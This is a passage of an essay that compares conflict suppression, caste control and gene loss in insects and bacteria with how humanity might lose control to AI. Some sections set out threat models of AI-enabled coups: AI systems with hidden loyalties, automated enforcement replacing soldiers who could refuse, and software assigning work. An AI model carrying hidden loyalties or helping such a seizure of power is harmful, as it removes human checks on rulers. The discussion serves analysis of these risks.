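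When a queen mates with one male, a worker's relatedness to her nephews is 0.375, compared with 0.25 to her brothers. With two mates, she is equally related to both. With more than two, a worker gains genetically by destroying other workers' eggs so that the colony can raise the queen's sons. Christopher Starr suggested this in 1984, and Francis Ratnieks worked out the genetics in 1988. Honeybee queens mate with about ten males, which lowers a worker's relatedness to her nephews to 0.15. In 1989, Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher reported that honeybee workers do kill one another's eggs.

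Kinship alone would not make workers so restrained. In *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculated how many workers should lay eggs in a large colony without policing. If too many lay, too few work and the colony raises fewer young. The balance comes when the proportion of layers is (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the relatedness among workers. This is 14% if the queen mates once (*r* = 0.75) and 54% in honeybees (*r* = 0.3). In real honeybee colonies with a queen, fewer than one worker in a thousand tries to lay.

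Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) tested the effect of policing by comparing the honeybee with nine species of wasp. They measured how effective policing was by how much worse worker-laid eggs survived than queen-laid ones, and dissected workers to see which had active ovaries. The table gives their figures for five of the species.

| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers laying, with queen | Workers laying, without queen |
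|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper wasp (*Polistes chinensis*) | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |
| Saxon wasp (*Dolichovespula saxonica*) | 0.62 | 87.5% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| Hornet (*Vespa crabro*) | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Common wasp (*Vespula vulgaris*) | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| Honeybee (*Apis mellifera*) | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |

Across all ten species, fewer workers laid eggs where policing was more effective (a correlation of −0.94). More workers laid eggs where they were more closely related (0.82), the opposite of what kinship alone would predict. In colonies that had lost their queen, policing stopped, and fewer workers laid eggs where they were more closely related (−0.79), as kinship would predict. Honeybee workers are the most restrained of the ten in colonies with a queen but the least restrained once she is gone.

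Ten species is a small sample, though Wenseleers and Ratnieks got similar results after allowing for shared ancestry. The comparison of colonies before and after the queen's death is also fairly persuasive, because her death does not change how closely the workers are related to one another.

Biologists still dispute why policing evolved. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, compared 50 species of ants, bees and wasps and found no significant link between relatedness and the share of males that were workers' sons. In 30 of the 43 species where workers were more closely related to workers' sons than to the queen's, workers still produced less than 10% of the males. Hammond and Keller concluded that the main reason for policing is often efficiency, because workers that compete to lay eggs spend less time foraging and raising the brood.

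Ratnieks and Wenseleers answer with a larger comparison of 90 species. Workers' sons made up 0.14% of adult males where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14% where they were more closely related to other workers' sons. This hundredfold difference makes it hard to dismiss relatedness, but they accept that much of the variation remains unexplained. Hornets, for example, police effectively although their queens usually mate once. *Evolution of worker policing* (2016) gives a theoretical reason to expect exceptions, finding that small effects of policing on colony efficiency can overturn the prediction from relatedness. In both explanations, policing benefits the workers that do it, either by favoring their closer relatives or by making the colony more productive.

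Workers that escape policing can pass on the traits that helped them do so, unlike most tumours. Some Cape honeybee workers lay eggs that other bees fail to destroy, possibly because the eggs smell like a queen's. Workers of two Asian honeybee species lay eggs in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing. Bumblebee queens eat their workers' eggs, and the workers sometimes kill the queen.

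### Boomsma and Bourke on the role of conflict

Policing may keep modern colonies together without having helped to create them. Boomsma argues that suppressing conflict played almost no part in how bodies or colonies originated. If parents pair for life, a helper passes on its genes equally well by raising siblings or offspring, so there is no conflict with its parents over helping that would need to be suppressed. Boomsma dates the transition to when helpers become physically committed to their role for life. Worker policing evolved after that and so counts as a refinement.

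Bourke agrees that bodies began with little conflict among their cells, since they were small clones with few mutations. But he points out that these cells had inherited solutions to older conflicts, including fair meiosis and the transmission of mitochondria from only one parent. Early bodies had little conflict partly because evolution had already suppressed conflict inside their cells.

Colonies are different because family members are not genetically identical. Bourke agrees that a young female in the earliest colonies had no conflict with her family over whether to help, but she might still have had one over whether to grow up as a worker. If she became a worker so that a sister could become a queen, she gave up offspring (relatedness 0.5) for nieces and nephews (0.25, or 0.375 in bees, ants and wasps).

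Another conflict concerned who would replace the queen. A worker that took over would lose nothing genetically, because her relatedness to her offspring would be the same as to the siblings they replaced (0.5). The old queen would get grandchildren (0.25) in place of offspring (0.5), and the other workers would get nieces and nephews in place of siblings. In a small colony, a worker had a reasonable chance of inheriting the nest. Bourke therefore expects early workers to have resisted losing the ability to mate until colonies grew too large for that chance to be worth keeping.

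Boomsma argues that permanent worker castes evolved only in closed families, where no daughter mated with an outsider and stayed. The insect family tree gives this some support, since species with permanent castes do not seem to descend from the more open societies alive today. Bourke doubts that this evidence rules out an earlier open stage. Worker bumblebees and many worker wasps still have the organ that stores sperm, which suggests that workers lost their reproductive abilities gradually.

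They also disagree about what conflict does once a colony exists. Boomsma holds that it affects how a colony divides its resources, for example between sons and daughters, but has little effect on how the colony gathers them. *The geometry of evolutionary conflict* (Rautiala and Gardner, 2023) gives a theoretical reason to doubt this. In its model, two parties have different optimal values for one trait and the same optimal values for all the others. Mutations that help one party on the disputed trait also shift the undisputed traits at random, so those never reach their optimal values either. With two or more traits, each party typically ends up further from its optimum than if it had given in. The damage is greatest when the parties are equally powerful. If each mutation affects only one trait, the conflict doesn't disturb the undisputed traits.

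Part of the dispute is about where a colony's origin ends and its later elaboration begins, which evidence cannot settle. There is more agreement on the order of events. Wenseleers and Ratnieks also think that high relatedness was probably necessary for workers to evolve, and they find little evidence that parents forced the first workers to help. Coercion seems to have become important later, when queens took more mates and relatedness fell. A union of humans and AI could not begin with this long period of shared genetic interest, so it would need some other source of restraint from the outset.

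### Enforcers who can refuse

Ratnieks and Wenseleers point out that coercion in insect colonies usually produces inequality among relatives, whereas among unrelated people it often produces fairness. They cite a comparison of 15 small-scale societies in which people cooperated more where they punished uncooperative members more. In such societies the people who enforce the rules also live under them, but in large states rulers pay specialists to enforce rules on everyone else.

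Those specialists are people, and they may refuse to cooperate. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government in August 1991, commanders of an elite security unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Refusal does not always succeed. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops against protesters in Beijing. The authorities removed and later imprisoned him, and other units opened fire that June. But a ruler has to find units that will obey, and the risk of finding too few makes some orders too dangerous to give.

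Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this check. Seizing power has always required the help of many people, such as soldiers and officials. If AI systems could do their work, a small group or even one person might need almost nobody's consent. The danger could come from a head of state who openly replaces staff with AI systems that obey no one else. It could also come from someone who builds hidden loyalties into systems that a government later adopts, or from a group with sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, weapons design or hacking.

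A state's dependence on its citizens' willingness to police one another is one part of what Kulveit and colleagues call implicit alignment. It is separate from the state's need for taxes and productive workers, and either might end before the other.

Automation has so far gone further in watching people than in using force on them. London's Metropolitan Police reported in July 2025 that live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a list of wanted people, had led officers to make about 1,000 arrests since the start of 2024. In the same month, Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade reported that its members had used only remotely operated aerial drones and ground robots to capture Russian soldiers. These technologies reduce the number of people an operation needs, or the danger those people face, but they still depend on humans who could refuse to take part.

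The power to refuse may also move from soldiers to the companies that supply the software. In February 2026 the AI developer Anthropic declined to let the US Department of Defense use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In response, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. A supplier's refusal is a weaker check than a mutiny in one respect, because a government can look for another supplier before it needs the system but has no time to replace an army that wavers in front of a crowd.

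### Who gains from enforcement

Worker policing in honeybees leaves every worker better off than she would be if nobody policed, including the workers whose eggs are destroyed. Any one worker's sons would be a tiny fraction of the males in a colony of many thousands, so she loses little when her eggs are destroyed. If every worker laid eggs without interference, the average male would be her nephew, with a relatedness of about 0.15, whereas with policing he is her brother, with a relatedness of 0.25.

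Workers also tend to stop policing when it no longer benefits them. Honeybee workers stop after their queen dies, which lets the colony raise a last batch of workers' sons. Hammond and Keller report that Saxon wasp workers police only in colonies whose queen has mated more than once. This is the closest insect parallel to soldiers refusing orders, because the workers that police are members of the colony and what they do depends on their own interests.

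Queens police because they are more closely related to their sons (0.5) than to their daughters' sons (0.25). A queen therefore gains by eating workers' eggs even if she has mated only once and the workers would, on relatedness alone, be better off without her interference. This makes queen policing more like enforcement by a ruler than worker policing is. It is most common in small colonies, presumably because one animal cannot inspect every cell of a large nest. In the large colonies of honeybees, the queen's near-monopoly on reproduction depends on thousands of workers that have their own reasons to maintain it.

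Automated enforcement could free a human ruler from that limit. A ruler with enough reliable machines could watch and coerce millions of people as closely as a paper wasp queen watches her nest, and the machines would not need to benefit. Frank's model suggests why enforcement would spread if it took fewer resources. If *c* falls from 0.1 to 0.01, policing is beneficial at any relatedness below 0.99, even in groups whose members hardly compete. But the benefits of policing in the model depend on an equal division of what it protects. Machines could stop citizens from taking from the state or one another while leaving the ruler free to take from everyone.

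Frank also discusses what he calls domestication, in which a powerful partner controls weaker ones, as when a host blocks competition among the microbes inside it. Domestication resembles automated enforcement more closely than mutual policing does, because the host is unrelated to its microbes and does not live under the rules it imposes. But a host benefits from this control mainly when competition among its microbes would otherwise drain its resources, whereas a ruler may suppress people who do not drain the state's resources and only threaten the ruler's position.

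Machines need not serve rulers in this way. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers and governments prohibit AI systems from helping with coups and test them for hidden loyalties. Human police and soldiers have often carried out atrocities, so a system that reliably refused unlawful orders might be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. But somebody has to build that refusal in and prevent those in power from removing it, whereas insects and soldiers can withhold their cooperation without being designed to.

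Under the test for counterparts, automated enforcement partly matches policing by queens and domestication by hosts. The causes are similar, since in each case a powerful party gains by suppressing what others do and is able to do so. The losses differ, because a policed wasp loses sons, while people under automated enforcement would lose control over their government. Worker policing is a poorer match, because it arises from a benefit to the members who carry it out. Fair meiosis, inheritance of organelles from one parent and early separation of the germline have no counterpart, because they work by controlling which genes reach the next generation.

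## Division of labour and who assigns the roles

When members of a group can no longer gain much at one another's expense, they can still gain by making the group more productive, for example by dividing the work, as the germline and soma do in most animals. Michod, Viossat and colleagues (2006) argue in *Life-history evolution and the origin of multicellularity* that cells give up their autonomy to the group as they specialise. A cell that specialises in either survival or reproduction can no longer do both on its own.

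Specialisation is separate from control over roles. A component may specialise in work it took up through its own development, or in work that other members of the collective imposed on it.

### When specialists do better than generalists

Suppose two cells each divide their effort between survival and reproduction. A cell that spends a share *x* of its effort on one function contributes *x*^α to it. Returns diminish if α is below 1 and accelerate if it is above 1, in which case doubling the effort more than doubles the contribution. The pair's output is its total contribution to survival multiplied by its total contribution to reproduction. Michod and colleagues multiply the totals because they assume that generations do not overlap, so a group's expected number of offspring is its chance of surviving to reproduce times the number it then produces. A group that fails at either function therefore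 leaves no descendants.

If both cells are generalists that split their effort evenly, each total is 2 × 0.5^α and the output is 4^(1 − α). If one cell works only on survival and the other only on reproduction, each total is 1, and so is the output. Specialists therefore do better at α = 2, where generalists produce 0.25, and generalists do better at α = 0.5, where they produce 2. At α = 1 the two arrangements produce the same output.

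Specialising is beneficial only in a group. With α = 2, a solitary cell has an output of 0.0625 if it splits its effort evenly and zero if it specialises. Two specialists can each supply the function the other lacks, but neither could leave descendants if they separated.

One reason returns accelerate is that reproduction often requires some set-up effort. Suppose α is 1, but a cell needs to put 0.2 of its effort into set-up before it can reproduce. Two generalists then do best if each puts 0.6 of its effort into reproduction, of which 0.4 is productive, and 0.4 into survival. Their combined output is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the two cells specialise, only one of them needs the set-up effort, and their combined output is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8.

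Michod and colleagues think that a burden of this kind drove specialisation in the volvocine algae, a group of green algae that ranges from single cells to the large colonies of *Volvox*. In many of these species, a reproducing cell first grows and then divides rapidly into all the cells of a new colony. It must grow about 32-fold to found a colony of 32 cells, so the burden rises with colony size. Reproduction also interferes with swimming. A cell can divide at most five times, producing 32 cells, before its flagella, the whip-like threads that propel it, stop working. A larger colony therefore benefits from having some cells that keep swimming while others divide.

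The model also predicts that the first specialists will be cells that give up reproduction, if returns would diminish without the set-up cost. Cells that do nothing but reproduce evolve only if avoiding the set-up cost saves even more.

An experiment on a single-celled relative of *Volvox* supports part of this account. *The evolution of convex trade-offs enables the transition towards multicellularity* describes how researchers exposed ten genetically uniform lines of the alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* to rotifers, tiny animals that eat it. Within 500 generations, some algae had evolved to grow in groups and had the kind of trade-off between survival and reproduction that favours specialists.

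### Sparse connections and the need for coordination

In *Topological constraints in early multicellularity favor reproductive division of labor*, Yanni, Jacobeen and colleagues (2020) found that division of labour between helpers and reproducers can arise without accelerating returns in groups whose cells share with only a few neighbours. Theorists had long thought such returns were necessary. In the model, cells can share what they contribute to survival, but no cell can reproduce on another's behalf, so the model multiplies each cell's survival by its reproduction and adds up the results.

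In one example, four cells form a ring, and each divides its survival contribution equally among itself and its two neighbours. With α = 1, four generalists have an output of 4 × ½ × ½ = 1. If helpers and reproducers alternate around the ring, each reproducer receives a third of a unit from each of two helpers, and the group's output is 2 × ⅔ = 1.33. At α = 0.9, where returns diminish slightly, specialists still have a higher output (1.33) than generalists (1.15).

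The ring favours specialists because less help is wasted. Each helper passes two-thirds of its contribution to reproducers. If all four cells shared equally with one another, half of each contribution would stay with the helpers, which do not reproduce, and the specialists' output at α = 1 would fall to 1. Yanni and colleagues found the same pattern in random networks, where specialists could win despite diminishing returns when connections were sparse, but not when the cells were isolated or all connected to one another. Many simple multicellular organisms grow as filaments or branching chains, so sparse connections are common.

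Cooper, Frost and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups* that this result depends on coordination. Helpers and reproducers have to alternate around the ring. If each cell took one of the two roles at random, with equal odds, a reproducer would have on average one helper beside it instead of two. The average output at α = 1 would then be 0.67, below the generalists' 1. In the models they examined, uncoordinated specialists succeeded only with accelerating returns. They concluded that a way to coordinate roles must evolve before or alongside division of labour, which may limit how often sparse connections alone have started the process.

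In *Volvox carteri*, the mother cell assigns the roles. Some of its divisions are unequal and produce a few large cells and many small ones. *Rapid Transition towards the Division of Labor via Evolution of Developmental Plasticity* (Gavrilets, 2010) explains that a gene called *regA* then blocks reproductive development in the small cells, while *lag* blocks the development of body functions in the large ones. Every cell inherits the genes for both roles, and its size determines which role it takes. No cell would gain genetically by resisting its role, because the cells of a colony are clones.

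### Group size and specialisation

Volvocine colonies of 8 to 32 cells have no specialised cells. Colonies of 64 to 128 cells partly divide the work, and *Volvox* colonies, with 500 to 50,000 cells, have completely separate reproductive and body cells. Size may not cause this pattern directly. In Gavrilets's model, which leaves out set-up burdens that grow with the colony, the number of cells has little effect on whether specialists evolve. Gavrilets suggests that size matters through its side effects. For instance, cells deep inside a large colony contribute little to swimming, so they lose little by giving it up. A small colony that relies on two or three cells for some function is also vulnerable if one of them fails.

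In insects, conflict is another reason. Bourke has argued since 1999 that workers in larger colonies have less to gain from keeping the ability to mate, because each has less chance of replacing the queen. Specialised workers then make the colony more productive, which lets it grow further. Biologists call this the size–complexity hypothesis.

In *Colony size predicts division of labour in attine ants*, Ferguson-Gow, Sumner and colleagues (2014) tested the link between colony size and division of labour in fungus-growing ants, whose colonies range from 16 workers to about 6 million. Larger colonies had workers of more varied sizes and a greater size difference between queens and workers. However, the main analysis covered only 19 species, and the correlation could also arise because specialisation allows colonies to grow.

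Two larger comparisons used the ant family tree to estimate which change came first. *Larger colony sizes favoured the evolution of more worker castes in ants* (Bell-Roberts, Turner and colleagues, 2024) used data on 794 species. About three-quarters of the species have only one physical type of worker. Extra types evolved at least 27 times, and in the analysis of evolutionary order they appeared only in lineages with more than 300 workers per colony, the median for ants. Ancestors of the species that gained extra types had an estimated 1,000 workers per colony, compared with about 280 for the others, although both estimates are very uncertain.

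In *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers*, Turner, Bell-Roberts and colleagues (2026) found that larger colonies favoured bigger differences between queens and workers. In the most extreme species they measured, a driver ant, the queen has roughly 350 times the volume of the smallest workers. Larger colonies also favoured workers losing the ability to mate, and one analysis suggested that this loss in turn helped colonies grow. But colony size did not predict whether workers were completely sterile, so it explains only some of what workers lose.

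### Who decides which larvae become queens

A bee colony needs many workers and very few queens, but a female larva often has a genetic interest in becoming a queen, because she is more closely related to her own offspring than to a sister's. Whether she can act on that interest depends on who controls her development. *Kin conflict over caste determination in social Hymenoptera* (Bourke and Ratnieks, 1999) argues that larvae have the most power where they control their own food supply and queens are about the same size as workers.

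Honeybee larvae meet neither condition. A queen is about twice the size of a worker, and a larva can grow that large only if nurses, the adult workers that tend the brood, feed her accordingly. Leimar, Hartfelder and colleagues (2012), in *Development and evolution of caste dimorphism in honeybees*, found no switch inside the larva that makes her either a queen or a worker. Larvae given a range of diets in experiments grew into a continuous range of adults between queen and worker. Hives contain two distinct kinds of female because nurses impose two distinct diets. Only about 1 female larva in 10,000 becomes a queen.

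Before a *Melipona* stingless bee larva hatches, workers stock her brood cell with all the food she will need. The cells are all the same size, and queens grow no larger than workers. Ferreira, Alves and colleagues (2024) report in *Toward greater realism in inclusive fitness models* that typically 5% to 15% of female larvae develop into queens. The average for the eight species they modelled was 8.4%, roughly 800 times the honeybee figure.

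Hardly any of these queens reign. Workers kill most of them or chase them out soon after they emerge. *Stingless bee classification and biology (Hymenoptera, Apidae)* adds that workers sometimes imprison unmated queens in chambers of wax and resin or in empty storage pots. A few are useful as replacements if the reigning queen dies, and others may head new colonies when the old one divides. A *Melipona* larva has more influence over her role than a honeybee larva, but if she becomes a queen she will probably die young.

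The surplus also harms the colony more than one would expect from the percentage. On the average figures that Ferreira and colleagues use, if no larvae became queens, a colony of 1,000 workers could raise 45.1 new workers a day and would lose 24.5, so it would grow by 20.6. If 8.4% of the female larvae become queens, the colony raises 41.3 workers a day and grows by 16.8. It then takes longer to grow large enough to divide, and produces about 18% fewer new colonies over time. If 45% became queens, worker deaths would cancel out births and the colony would never divide.

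Earlier models by Ratnieks, Wenseleers and others assumed that harm to the colony rises only in proportion to the number of queens. These models predicted that 14% to 20% of larvae should become queens, about twice the observed figure. Ferreira and colleagues allowed for worker deaths and predicted 10%, which is much closer. This supports the idea that larvae serve their own genetic interests, but does not prove that they alone control whether they become queens. The review of stingless bees gives more weight to what workers feed the larvae, so *Melipona* larvae may share control with the adults.

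As ants evolved, control seems to have moved from larvae to adults. Some ant larvae can stretch towards food and chew it, while others are passive and wait for adults to feed them portions. Matte and LeBoeuf (2025), in *Innovation in ant larval feeding*, compared these habits across the ant family tree, using measurements of queens and workers from 392 species. Linksvayer (2025), in *Social control drove ant evolution*, explains that passive larvae tend to have shorter necks and no teeth. In the evolutionary models that fitted best, the change to passive larvae promoted larger colonies and a greater difference between queens and workers. Adults also pass larvae a hormone that affects how large the larvae grow.

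The order of events is still uncertain. Linksvayer notes that the family trees in this work are reliable only down to genus, although closely related species often differ. Turner and colleagues emphasize colony size more as a cause. Both accounts fit Bourke's suggestion that an individual has less power to determine its own caste as the colony grows.

### How people and AI systems divide work

People and AI systems already have different abilities, and Cooper and colleagues show that such differences can make division of labour worthwhile even without accelerating returns. If one member of a group can do a task more efficiently than another, the group gains when each does what it is relatively good at. Economists call this comparative advantage. Cooper and colleagues expect these differences to matter less among clones, which start out nearly identical, and to be common in partnerships between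 species.

AI systems are better at some research tasks than others. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs but 25% of the time when writing the code that serves models to users. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

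Google DeepMind's figures from October 2026, as Decrypt reported them, show a similar division. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. Writing code and deciding what it should do used to be largely one job, but they are becoming separate, with people doing more of the deciding.

These laboratories adopt AI earlier and more heavily than most employers, so their figures are a poor guide to the typical workplace. Their division of labour is also changing very fast. A *Volvox* cell's role has been stable for millions of years, so selection has had time to fit the cell to it. OpenAI's success rate on tasks of a few hours doubled in seven months, so a person who specialises in whatever AI does badly may have to change specialism several times in a career.

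Specialisation alone is a poor explanation for disempowerment. In 1776 Adam Smith described a workshop where ten people divided up the steps of making pins and produced about 48,000 a day, though none could have made even 20 alone. Smith also thought that the size of the market limits the division of labour, much as colony size seems to limit it in ants. Economies have become far more specialised since then, and over the same period workers in many countries gained the vote and the right to form unions. Specialists depended on others for nearly everything, but the dependence was mutual.

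In the model of two specialists, both cells are indispensable because output is zero if either function is missing. People who work alongside AI have no such guarantee. An AI system that takes over one task may later learn the rest, whereas a *Volvox* body cell cannot normally take over reproduction. Specialisation does not ensure that people would still have enough work, which depends on total demand for human labour.

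Under the test for counterparts, specialisation is a partial match. The cause is the same, since partners with different abilities produce more when they divide the work, but the losses differ. Specialised cells can no longer reproduce or survive alone, while people who specialise alongside AI can still have children. Their functional autonomy was already limited, and it would shrink further if they lost skills they stopped using.

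### Software that assigns work

An economy can be highly specialised whether the state assigns jobs or people choose them. The Soviet Union and the United States both trained engineers, doctors and teachers, but the Soviet state assigned new graduates to their first jobs, usually for about three years. Most market economies rely heavily on wages to allocate workers. If too many people train as lawyers, pay falls and some choose other work. *Melipona* colonies kill surplus queens, and honeybee nurses prevent a surplus by controlling what larvae eat. A labour market can correct a surplus while leaving people some choice, though the choice is narrow for anyone who urgently needs a wage.

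Managers assign most of the work inside a firm, and software increasingly does part of this for them. Algorithmic management is the use of software to fully or partly automate managers' tasks, such as setting schedules, allocating jobs, monitoring staff and evaluating their performance. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (OECD, 2025) surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries. About 90% of firms in the United States used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 40% in Japan.

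A firm counts towards those percentages if it has even one tool, which may be ordinary scheduling software without any AI, and a manager may be free to overrule it. The survey is therefore better evidence that firms commonly use software to help manage people than that software makes the final decisions. Most managers thought the tools improved their decisions. Their concerns included not knowing who is accountable for a tool's mistakes and finding it hard to follow how a tool reached its result. Employees will find it harder to contest a shift or a poor rating if their manager cannot explain it.

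Honeybee colonies and firms resemble each other more in how roles are controlled than in how members specialise. In both, those who control the resources gain by assigning roles, because individuals might otherwise choose roles that suit the collective less well. Larvae and employees both lose some influence over what they do. *Melipona* bees show how much free choice can harm a collective, and firms that face comparable harm have a reason to assign work more tightly. Software makes that cheaper because it can direct thousands of people individually at once.

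Employees lose much less autonomy than larvae do. They can resign, retrain or join a union, while a honeybee worker can never become a queen. Employees also lost much of their say over daily tasks to human managers long before employers used algorithms. But the nurses that leave a honeybee larva almost no choice are her sisters and share many of her genetic interests, whereas an employer's interests may overlap with an employee's only while the job lasts.

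Algorithmic management mostly shifts control from employees to employers, who are also people. For humanity as a whole to lose control in this way, AI systems would have to set the goals and assign the work, with no one able to overrule them. At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, researchers still usually hand tasks to agents, and engineers steer most code changes. People there are in the position of the nurses, and they could lose it without anyone deciding that they should, if the mistakes prevented by checking each assignment no longer justified the effort.

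## Losing unused abilities and becoming dependent

When a component specialises, evolution tends to remove the abilities it no longer uses. Suppose a bacterium makes a nutrient it cannot live without. As long as it has no other source, mutants that cannot make the nutrient die. If a partner begins to supply it, those mutants survive, and selection no longer preserves the gene for making it. The mutants may then outgrow the rest because they save the energy and materials needed to make the nutrient. Even if they save nothing, they may become common by chance, which biologists call genetic drift. Once every member of the lineage carries the broken gene, the lineage cannot live without its supplier.

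This process requires no coercion, and each step can benefit the organism that takes it. It also resembles the common worry that people will forget how to do what AI does for them.

### The Black Queen hypothesis

The marine bacterium *Prochlorococcus* is the most abundant photosynthetic organism in the open ocean, but it relies on other microbes to destroy the hydrogen peroxide around it. Sunlight produces hydrogen peroxide in seawater, and sterile seawater can accumulate enough in a few hours to kill a pure culture of *Prochlorococcus*. Most strains of a related group, *Synechococcus*, have a gene for an enzyme that breaks the peroxide down, but *Prochlorococcus* has lost that gene.

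*The Black Queen Hypothesis* (Morris, Lenski and Zinser, 2012) argues that natural selection favoured the loss. The enzyme contains a lot of iron, which is scarce in much of the ocean, and a cell without the enzyme needs about 0.2% less iron. If growth speeds up by the same 0.2% and cells double once a day, the ratio of mutants without the gene to other cells rises by about 0.14% a day. At that rate, the descendants of one mutant would make up 99% of a global population of 10²⁵ cells in less than 125 years.

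The saving is useful only if the neighbours destroy enough peroxide. In the simplest version of the model, a cell with no protection of its own grows at a fraction *k*/*k*ₘ of its maximum rate, where *k* is the rate at which its neighbours remove peroxide and *k*ₘ is the removal rate it needs for full growth. The mutation spreads if the saving, *B*, exceeds the lost growth, 1 − *k*/*k*ₘ. A saving of *B* = 0.002 can therefore lead to dependence only where the neighbours supply more than 99.8% of the protection the cell needs. As more species lose the gene, this supply falls, until the lost growth exceeds the saving and the mutation stops spreading.

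The hypothesis takes its name from the card game Hearts, in which players usually try to avoid the queen of spades but one player has to take it. Species that keep the gene help their neighbours without making a sacrifice for them. Peroxide crosses cell membranes about as easily as water does, so a cell that clears its own interior also lowers the level outside. *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities* calls such species passive helpers and points out that, unlike cooperators, they need not be related to those they help. *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress* found that other photosynthetic microbes that compete with *Prochlorococcus* also protect it.

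One loss also makes the next more likely. A cell that has lost a function needs fewer resources, so another saving of the same size is a larger share of what it needs. Morris and colleagues therefore expect many communities to contain many dependent organisms and a few helpers that keep a wide range of functions. In some surface waters, *Prochlorococcus* and another bacterium without the enzyme make up at least half of all microbes, and a minority of the microbes protects the rest.

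### Bacteria that stopped making amino acids

Researchers have inferred the history of *Prochlorococcus* from family trees and present-day chemistry, but they can test the same logic in the laboratory. In *Less is more*, D’Souza, Waschina and colleagues (2014) compared bacteria that can make everything they need with 20 mutants, each unable to make one amino acid, vitamin or building block of DNA. When the researchers supplied the missing nutrient, almost all the mutants had a growth advantage, of around 13%. That is more than 60 times the saving that Morris and colleagues estimated for the peroxide gene.

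Those researchers had deleted the genes themselves. To test whether dependence would also evolve without deliberate deletions, D'Souza and Kost (2016), in *Experimental Evolution of Metabolic Dependency in Bacteria*, grew eight populations of *E. coli* with all 20 amino acids and eight without any. After 2,000 generations, six of the eight populations with amino acids contained cells that could no longer make some of them. These cells needed ten amino acids on average, and a few needed all 20. They outcompeted their ancestor when amino acids were present but lost to it when amino acids were absent.

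Dependence evolved readily in this experiment, but it did not take over. After 1,500 generations, dependent cells made up 5.7% to 20% of the populations in which they appeared, but after 2,000 they made up only 0.6% to 7.5%. In one population they fell from 5.7% to below the detectable level.

Dependent cells also appeared in three of the populations that received no amino acids, where they presumably lived on what their neighbours leaked. Leaked amino acids seem to support only slow growth. In *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities*, Ramesh, Fara and colleagues (2026) placed dependent mutants among normal cells in tiny chambers and tracked the growth of each cell. On leaked amino acids alone, the mutants took about 181 minutes to double, while normal cells took 60. Mutants surrounded by other mutants grew even more slowly, because they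 all drew on the same small supply. When the researchers added the missing amino acid, the mutants doubled in 46 minutes and normal cells in 50.

Losing an ability is therefore worthwhile only when the environment supplies plenty of what that ability provides, which may be why so many bacteria have stayed independent. D'Souza and colleagues analysed the metabolism of 949 bacteria and concluded that dependence was probably very common. But *Bacterial Amino Acid Auxotrophies Enable Energetically Costlier Proteomes* notes that such estimates may have been too high, because biologists did not know all the ways bacteria make amino acids. According to CEAB-CSIC, a Spanish research institute, 80% of bacteria can make all their own amino acids. The other 20% do best in places rich in amino acids, such as the human gut and dairy products. Animals are much more dependent than most bacteria, since nearly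 all have lost the ability to make about half of the 20 amino acids and must get those from food.

### How the genomes of insect endosymbionts shrank

An endosymbiont, which lives inside the cells of another organism, has a steadier supply of nutrients than most free-living bacteria. *Buchnera* lives in 60 to 80 huge cells inside an aphid and makes amino acids that are scarce in the aphid's diet of plant sap. Aphid mothers pass the bacteria to their young. According to *Genome sequence of the endocellular bacterial symbiont of aphids Buchnera sp. APS*, one strain's genome has 640,681 base pairs of DNA. That is about a seventh the size of the genome of *E. coli*, a relative. Neither *Buchnera* nor the aphid can reproduce without the other.

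Most of the shrinkage of the *Buchnera* genome happened early. *Tempo and mode of early gene loss in endosymbiotic bacteria from insects* (Delmotte, Rispe and colleagues, 2006) cites an estimate that the ancestor of today's strains had already lost more than 1,000 genes. Since then, the strains have lost roughly one gene every two or three million years.

Biologists disagree about how much of this loss was adaptive. An aphid passes only some of its bacteria to each offspring. This bottleneck makes chance matter more in which genes survive, so even a useful gene can disappear. For example, endosymbionts have lost genes for repairing DNA, which probably didn't benefit them. When researchers regrew *Salmonella* populations from a single cell every day, those bacteria also lost large amounts of DNA, and the losses often harmed them.

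Delmotte and colleagues found that chance alone did not explain which genes endosymbionts lost. They scored genes by how strongly selection seemed to have tuned them for efficient use in *E. coli*. The ancestors of five endosymbionts had lost 123 of the 158 genes with the lowest scores but only 22 of the 166 with the highest. Selection had evidently protected many of the more important genes, whether or not it had also favoured losing the others.

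The most extreme known case is *Vidania*, an endosymbiont of sap-feeding insects called planthoppers. Michalik, Franco and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses* that it has lived in them for about 263 million years. Its ancestor had at least 169 genes and could make seven amino acids. In two lineages, the genome has separately shrunk to about 50,000 and 52,000 base pairs, the smallest known for any bacterium. These lineages have 68 and 62 protein-coding genes with known functions, about as many as the most gene-rich mitochondria have, and both can still make just one amino acid, phenylalanine. The smallest genome that lets an engineered bacterium live by itself is about ten times larger.

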